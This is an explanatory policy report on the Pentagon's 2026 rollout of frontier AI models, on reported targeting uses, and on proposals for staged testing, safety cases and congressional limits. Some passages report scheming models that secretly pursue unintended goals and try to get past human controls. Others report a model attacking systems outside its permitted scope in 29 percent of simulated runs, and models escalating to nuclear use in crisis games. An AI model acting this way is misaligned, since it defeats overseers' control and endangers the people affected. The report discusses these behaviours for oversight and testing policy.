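The Pentagon's largest rollout of frontier models is its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, which opened for unclassified work in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On the first day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on workers' screens and surprised some of them, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The platform had a reported 1.3 million users by May and 1.7 million by the end of August, more than half of the department's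 3 million staff. The published total doesn't distinguish regular users from everyone who has ever logged in, so it is unclear how many staff use the platform regularly.

Other models took longer. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would go live on the platform "later this month". Konkel and Kelley (2026) report in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that the department agreed in February to add ChatGPT, and that in June OpenAI expected an "early July" debut. Both models arrived on August 31, Grok seven months late and ChatGPT about eight weeks after OpenAI's estimate. Vincent (2026) recounts in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Claude was due to join them, but the dispute over Anthropic's usage limits ended that plan.

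*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes ChatGPT's arrival to "months of security testing". Both new products passed Impact Level 5, the department's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. So the security checks seem to have stayed in place after the memo, at least for these products.

The Pentagon's 30-day rule counts from the public release of a particular model, and OpenAI can replace the model inside ChatGPT. The version that staff got on August 31 might have contained a model that was two weeks old or nine months old, so the date alone doesn't show that the Pentagon missed its deadline by half a year. Getting a new supplier's product onto a secure network should also take longer than updating one that is already there. Some of the delay may have come from contract negotiations, since OpenAI and the Pentagon were still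 amending terms in March.

A fairer test would be how long ChatGPT's military version takes to get each of OpenAI's next two public models. The memo told the CDAO to establish a 30-day rhythm but set no deadline for achieving it. The summer did show that an order from top leadership did not remove the need for seven months of work.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The best-known military uses of a frontier model involved Claude. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The sources said the model had run through the systems of Palantir, a defense software company. They did not say what it had contributed, which might have been anything from helping choose a landing site to summarizing documents. Anthropic declined to comment on whether anyone had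 used Claude in a specific operation.

The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to help identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. The war began on February 28, the day after President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products and during the Pentagon's phase-out period. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, publicly confirmed in March that they were using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions on what to strike, but he did not name Claude. It is therefore well established that AI helped with targeting in Iran, but Claude's involvement, though well reported, has not been officially confirmed.

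A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at the same time. If one person needed half an hour to examine each target, the whole list would take 500 hours of work, which 63 people on eight-hour shifts could finish in a day. A large military headquarters has that many people, though the number of targets alone isn't enough to tell whether they examined each one carefully or simply approved what appeared on the screen.

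Neither operation shows how well the 30-day rule works. The Venezuela raid took place six days before Hegseth signed the memo. Commanders may have trusted Claude partly because their staff already knew it, which would be a reason to keep a familiar model rather than switch to the newest one.

### What NSPM-11 ordered, and whether it happened

In June, President Trump ordered both faster adoption and better testing of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Agencies had the same deadline to start a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do and to update their purchasing procedures for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. They therefore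 had to revise those procedures before the testing methods were settled.

Officials had to submit the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, but had to publish them only "where appropriate". Some of the methods may be classified. Unless the White House makes an announcement, outsiders can't tell whether officials missed the deadline or met it in private. It is also unclear how demanding the methods need to be. The president defined reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", but gave no acceptable failure rate, even though every frontier model sometimes fails.

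NSPM-11 also required a revised directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by September 3. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors a narrower update and points out that people disagree about what an "autonomous weapon" is.

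Segye Ilbo reported that the revised directive was still not public in late September, more than three weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished it without releasing it. The directive was due a month before the testing methods it would presumably rely on. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

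At talks in Geneva that month, the United States and Russia led last-minute edits to a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, according to anonymous sources cited by The Washington Post. The edits removed requirements that such weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way and that a person review AI-chosen targets before an attack. The State Department did not respond to the Post's questions. The Post noted that the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The edits are at most suggestive of where American policy is heading, because a government can oppose an international rule and still keep a similar one at home.

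Even a strict directive might not cover what Claude reportedly did in Iran. A model that drafts a target list for an officer is probably not part of a weapon, so the ordinary rules on testing software and training staff matter most for it.

### What is known about harm

No public evidence shows that a frontier model caused a wrongful death because the Pentagon fielded it too soon. Such a case would be hard to find, since the logs are secret and an officer approves each strike. The available evidence comes from simulations, older weapons and experiments with human participants.

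For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, although some temporarily reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

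This result is worrying but easy to overinterpret. Nobody proposes to let a chatbot command nuclear forces, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game or a story, in which nuclear weapons usually do get used. The study also had no human players for comparison. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and gave the same crisis to older OpenAI models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions. They could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. This sensitivity to details is probably the more practical danger for staff officers who ask a model for options, because two officers who describe the same crisis slightly differently could get different advice.

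Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment on this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might do better. Still, GenAI.mil has just taken more than a million people from no experience with such tools to a little, the level at which participants trusted AI too much.

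Suppose a model puts 50 wrong targets on a list of 1,000. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors leave 10 on the list. If they come to trust the model and catch only 40 percent, they leave 30. No test of the model alone would detect the difference, because the model hasn't changed.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third case, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted his aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also pointed to the scale of the campaign, in which 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot units created potentially millions of encounters between the missiles and friendly aircraft. Even a very rare failure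 was therefore likely to kill someone.

The Patriot was not a new weapon in 2003, so these deaths are weaker evidence about early fielding than about what happens when a system moves from limited tests to heavy use. The board also found that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises. Nobody had fixed the fault, so more testing would not have saved the airmen unless someone also had the authority and money to act on the results.

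GAO auditors have warned for years about the cost of buying weapons before testing ends. Their best-known example is the F-35 fighter. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft, and the government had to pay to correct faults in jets it already owned. The comparison is weaker for software, because replacing a model costs far less than rebuilding an aircraft. But retraining staff and finding every report they wrote using a faulty model are still expensive.

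### The case for learning in use

Most of the Pentagon's uses for these models are very different from targeting. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Emil Michael told an audience in June that AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each one, which is optimistic, the total would be 273,000 hours, or about 130 people working full time for a year. Delaying this use for six months to rule out an occasional bad paragraph would probably be a mistake.

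Paperwork carries risks too. Congress uses those reports to supervise the Pentagon, and an invented figure could cause it to miss a problem. Someone who knows the subject has to read the draft, and that time should also be counted.

Supporters of early use can also argue that a large workforce finds rare faults much faster than a test team. Suppose a model fails seriously once in a million requests and 1.7 million people each make one request a day. The model would then fail 1.7 times a day on average, whereas testers would need around 3 million runs to be fairly sure of seeing one failure. How soon the department hears about a failure depends on how many of the users who encounter one recognize and report it.

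| Share of serious failures that users report | Average wait for the first report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 hours |
| 10% | 6 days |
| 1% | 59 days |

In the first two rows, use in the field is an excellent test, and Hegseth's instruction to gather feedback "within days not years" looks wise. In the last row, the report of a fault arrives after the department was due to install a newer model, so the people who receive it have to work out whether the fault is still there. It is therefore useful to know what share of faults users report, and a program can learn this only by monitoring its system after deployment. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not say that this monitoring would happen.

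## Proposals for matching access to evidence

An agency that monitors a model in use can base its decisions about what the model does next on the results. It can start early on work where mistakes would do little harm, and wait for better evidence before moving to work where they would do serious harm. Most of the proposed remedies are versions of this idea or ways to make sure it is applied faithfully.

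### Widening permitted uses in stages

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, sets out a detailed plan for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An agency would first test a model in a controlled environment and then in real work, beginning with low-stakes tasks on unclassified information, such as automating documents. The model would get more sensitive data and more freedom to act only as results came in. If it did something worrying, testers would return it to the controlled environment, where they could rerun the same situation thousands of times to see what else it might have done.

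The agency would set acceptable failure rates before testing began, because an official who has already promised the military a model will be tempted to find a bad result acceptable. The rate would depend on the use and could be zero for warfighting, though no number of clean test runs can prove a rate of zero. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet set precise thresholds, so the agency would mainly use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results.

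Pistillo and Stix worry mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that people did not intend. They accept that no test can rule this out, so they also want agencies to test the controls around the model, such as human approval for important actions, on the assumption that the model is trying to get past them. Such tests work only if the human testers are at least as good at getting past the controls as the model would be, which is becoming harder to arrange for cyberattacks.

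The Pentagon could start without a new law. Its 2025 awards to frontier developers were prototype agreements, which can lead to larger production agreements if the prototype meets the "success metrics" in the contract. Pistillo and Stix propose writing the failure rates into those metrics, so a model that missed them would not get the production award. Testing would add little delay if it ran alongside the prototype work. The plan would fail if officials wrote easy metrics, and Hegseth has given them a reason to do so by rewarding speed. Apollo Research would benefit if agencies wanted more tests like its own, but the proposal would work with any competent tester.

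### A cyber-defense tool from first access to full use

Suppose an agency wants a tool, built on a new frontier model, that finds and repairs flaws in the agency's own networks. The agency and an outside tester first agree on what counts as a serious failure, such as touching a system that is not on the agency's list or breaking a service that people need. They then agree on four stages:

| Stage | What the tool may do | Work lost per serious failure | Clean runs needed to move on | Days |
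|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair a practice network | None | 300 | 14 |
| 2 | Scan the unclassified network and propose repairs, which staff check and make | 1 hour | 3,000 | 15 |
| 3 | Repair unclassified office computers by itself | 10 hours | 30,000 | 30 |
| 4 | Repair all systems, including classified ones | 100 hours | Monitoring continues | No limit |

By the rule of three, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1 percent. At that rate, 1,000 uses in stage 2 would lose 10 hours of work on average. After 3,000 clean runs the bound falls to 0.1 percent, so the average loss from 1,000 uses in stage 3 would also be at most about 10 hours, even though each failure does ten times as much damage. The same holds for stage 4, because each tenfold increase in possible damage requires ten times as many clean runs.

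The first stage would catch a badly behaved model quickly. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its limits in 29 percent of UK AISI's simulated runs. A model that did this at the same rate on the practice network would have about a 97 percent chance of failing within ten runs, before it touched a real system.

The agency can start using the tool on day 15 and reaches full use after 59 days, which would satisfy Hegseth's 30-day rule if he accepted a limited first deployment. If stage 2 provides 30 percent of the full benefit and stage 3 provides 60 percent, the agency loses the equivalent of about 36 days of full use, compared with 59 if it finished every test before using the tool.

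A single serious failure in stage 3 would not have to end the process. If the model stayed the same, the tester would need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to reach roughly the same bound, which would take 17 more days. But if the developer retrained the model to remove the fault, some of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

All these numbers are invented, and a real agency would have harder problems. Success on office computers is weak evidence about a network that controls a radar, so stage 4 should begin with a few systems. Staff also have to notice the failures. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.2 percent, instead of 0.1 percent.

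An agency already under attack may be unable to wait, so its head could be allowed to skip a stage if the permission expired within days and someone outside the program reviewed it. Without an expiry date, the exception would probably become routine in a department whose officials have orders to weigh risks as if at war.

### Who should run the tests

Outside testers matter most when staff want to move on but the results are not quite good enough. Mingyan Liu proposes outside assessors for the classified cyber tests under the June order in the Federation of American Scientists recommendations of October 2026. The Pentagon would choose them from its federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, works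 similarly.

Liu acknowledges that this adds time and expense. She considers both manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centers also do not depend on developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered.

The assessors are less independent of the agencies, because the Pentagon would pick them and Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies running the tests as an advantage. They would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at telling the NSA something it doesn't want to hear. Sending the findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well would help. The proposal covers only how the government assesses a model, not what the NSA does with it afterwards.

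The Pentagon's testing-oversight office, DOT&E, is the natural outside checker for military use. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A House Armed Services subcommittee's text offers a more practical idea. It would let the Pentagon set up regional testing hubs, which would shorten the queue without removing any tests.

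### A written safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) recommends that AI developers borrow more of those industries' methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before training a very large model, and that regulators could eventually block a model's release unless independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. This proposal concerns developing and releasing models. A military version would require the program office to write a safety case, and someone outside the program to accept it, before a model was used for a task such as helping to choose targets.

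Writing the argument down makes it easier to challenge. For stage 4 of the cyber tool, the agency might claim that the tool will not damage anything outside its list. The agency could cite the clean runs, a network that blocks access to other systems, and staff who can switch the tool off within a minute. A reviewer would see that almost none of the runs took place on classified systems. She would also ask who had checked the network settings, since a misconfigured router gave the models unintended help in UK AISI's hardest cyber test.

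*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. It highlights rare failures with large effects as a particular concern. The author of a safety case also usually wants approval. A good safety case takes weeks to write and review, which is reasonable for a targeting tool but excessive for one that fills in travel forms.

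### New versions and reports of failures

If developers release a model every two months, the cyber tool in the example will reach full use just as its successor arrives. The agency therefore needs a quicker way to test new versions. Wei and Shu argue that the government should control when it upgrades and be able to stay on one version or return to an earlier one. NSPM-11 partly supports this. According to Crowell & Moring, it requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they rely on.

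The agency could keep using the old version while testers ran the new one on the practice network and on recorded cases from stages 2 and 3. They could replay thousands of cases in a few days and look for repairs that differed from the old version's. The replay would not show how the network would have responded to those different repairs. Waiting does little harm as long as the old version works well, but it is dangerous if the old version has a fault that the new one fixes.

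Wei and Shu also want agencies to be able to replace one supplier's model with another's. This helps with testing, because an agency with no substitute will be under pressure to pass whatever version it gets.

Developers need to be told about faults too, because they usually cannot see what happens on a classified network. The House defense bill would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's version includes a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Neither description mentions a requirement to tell the developer.

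A report that a model misjudged the range of a particular Chinese radar would reveal what the agency was watching. Testers could try to reproduce the error with harmless data and report only that the model confuses units in badly labeled tables. If they couldn't reproduce it, the fault might stay secret while the developer's other customers kept using the model. NSPM-11 calls for partnerships in which the government helps willing companies vet their staff, so some developers may have more people who can receive a classified report.

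### What is binding so far

Few of these proposals are law. According to LawAI, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. It also requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Defense Department uses. These requirements bind the military but don't forbid any particular use.

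| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense act for fiscal 2026 | Law | Yes | Yes |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2027 | In negotiation | Not yet | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists' recommendations | Proposal | No | Only tests before early access |
| White House accord | Signed September 29 | No | No reported provision |
| Developers' pledges to host evaluators | Announced in September | No | No reported provision |
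| Order on congressional requests | Signed November 20, guidance pending | Yes, mainly through agencies' instructions | Yes, for contractors |

The 2027 bill may not pass in its current form. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that the Senate has not taken up its version since a vote to begin debate failed in July. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, the bills expire and the next Congress starts again under Democratic leadership.

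### Limits set by Congress

The Senate committee's text is the most developed set of legal limits. As the Arms Control Association describes it, operators must be able to supervise the systems it covers, intervene and take manual control. The department must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. If the final law covers software that only advises officers, those records would help investigators check a target list like the one Claude reportedly helped draw up in Iran. The text bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

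A legal limit has an important advantage over a contractual one because it would apply whichever company supplied the model, and no company would have to risk being blacklisted to defend it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department turned to other developers. But the committee's protections against domestic surveillance, the area where Anthropic thought existing law was too permissive, are less specific than those that several Democratic senators proposed.

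The committee also told the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House bill similarly pairs its incident program with a framework for deploying models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Such a framework could provide the standing approval process that Hegseth's monthly board lacks. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called in October for robust safeguards in the final act.

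Emil Michael makes the best argument for leaving room to change the rules. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he told senators the directive on autonomous weapons needs updating because of new threats and lessons from Iran. One of his examples is a space interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. A law that required a person to approve every shot could make that weapon useless. The Senate text mostly avoids this problem by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that wording is vague, so the department can decide what is appropriate.

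The Pentagon wants new legal authorities for its Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress could ask for testing rules in return.

### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable. The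 companies may later turn its terms into industry standards, and governments could write them into law.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since outside audits would be an improvement. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and under the four layers, no test result would require it to hold a model back.

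The companies have duties, but the agencies that decide how to use a model have none. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, although their companies help put models on the government's secure networks.

Dario Amodei had already pledged that month that Anthropic would host outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match him, the news agency ANI reported. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data suggest how much outside evaluators can learn. But they could see no more than the developer can of how officers use a model on a classified network. They can help an agency decide whether to adopt a model, but someone with access to the network has to check how it is used afterward. Civilian work on AI governance may not fill this gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, calls military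 uses important but leaves them out of its scope.

### The order on congressional requests

Congress needs information to enforce limits on military AI, and on November 20 Trump gave the White House more control over what contractors tell Congress by issuing Executive Order 14438. Contractors must now immediately notify the White House and their agency of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain internal discussions confidential. Companies that don't comply risk losing their contracts or eligibility for new ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

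The order does not forbid contractors to talk to Congress. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that the order also depends on agency instructions and on White House budget office guidance, which has no deadline. The administration argues that agencies must be able to discuss sensitive matters with contractors in confidence, and that the president should be able to claim privilege before a company hands over the information. This concern is fair when the subject is a classified cyber model, though some congressional committees already handle such secrets.

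Suppose a House committee asks OpenAI how often its model on GenAI.mil has given dangerous answers. OpenAI would have to tell the White House and might then wait for instructions. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports a law firm's warning that this could delay investigations, because officials have no deadline for their review. After a two-month delay, the answer might describe a model the Pentagon had already replaced.

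The company would also have to choose between risking contempt of Congress and risking retaliation from the executive branch. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order does not expressly protect a contractor that Congress holds in contempt. Even so, a developer that has watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic may well decide that defying the executive branch is more dangerous than defying Congress.

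It is unclear whether the order covers requests from GAO, such as any that follow up on its October report on military AI. Lawyers also asked whether it covers communications about export licensing. If it does, a developer with a federal contract might need to notify the White House before telling Congress about a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5.

Employees can still go to Congress themselves. Two laws protect contractors' staff who report serious dangers to public safety, and the order does not change them. But neither law applies to elements of the intelligence community, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). An engineer working on a model for the NSA may therefore have less protection than one working for the Army.

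The courts may have to settle how far the order reaches. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says he wants to examine contracts with private companies, among other subjects, so the first test could come soon after the new Congress meets on January 3.

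### The case against more checks

Each check adds people with their own interests. An auditor wants the next contract, a research center wants to keep its sponsor, and officials can use a safety office to hold up projects they dislike. Publishing the acceptable failure rates before testing would make the results harder to manipulate, but agencies will want to classify the rates for their most sensitive uses.

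Safety checks can also expose secrets. A safety case for a classified system describes how the system might fail, which would help an enemy who obtained it. An agency could bring a few cleared testers to the model instead of making more copies that spies could steal, but the agency would then have more influence over what the testers saw.

Michael worries that China will not wait. He told the senators that Chinese laboratories copy American models and remove the safeguards, and he put the American lead at six to 12 months. For most uses, a two-month staged approval fits within that lead. The objection to waiting is stronger for cyber defense, because an attacker can use the same kind of model against the agency throughout testing. That risk is the best reason to let the tool propose repairs on day 15, though it only weakly supports giving the tool unrestricted access to classified systems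 that day.

Unreliable models can also slow adoption. Pistillo and Stix argue that users will mistrust such models and Congress will not fund them, so an early failure in a serious operation could delay the Pentagon longer than the tests would have.

Other countries might be willing to discuss how they test military AI even if they won't agree to limit it. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which governments used throughout the Cold War to reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The United States could tell China which uses require human approval and how it handles failures, without sharing its models or test questions. China could lie in reply, but neither country would have to slow its work on military AI to talk.
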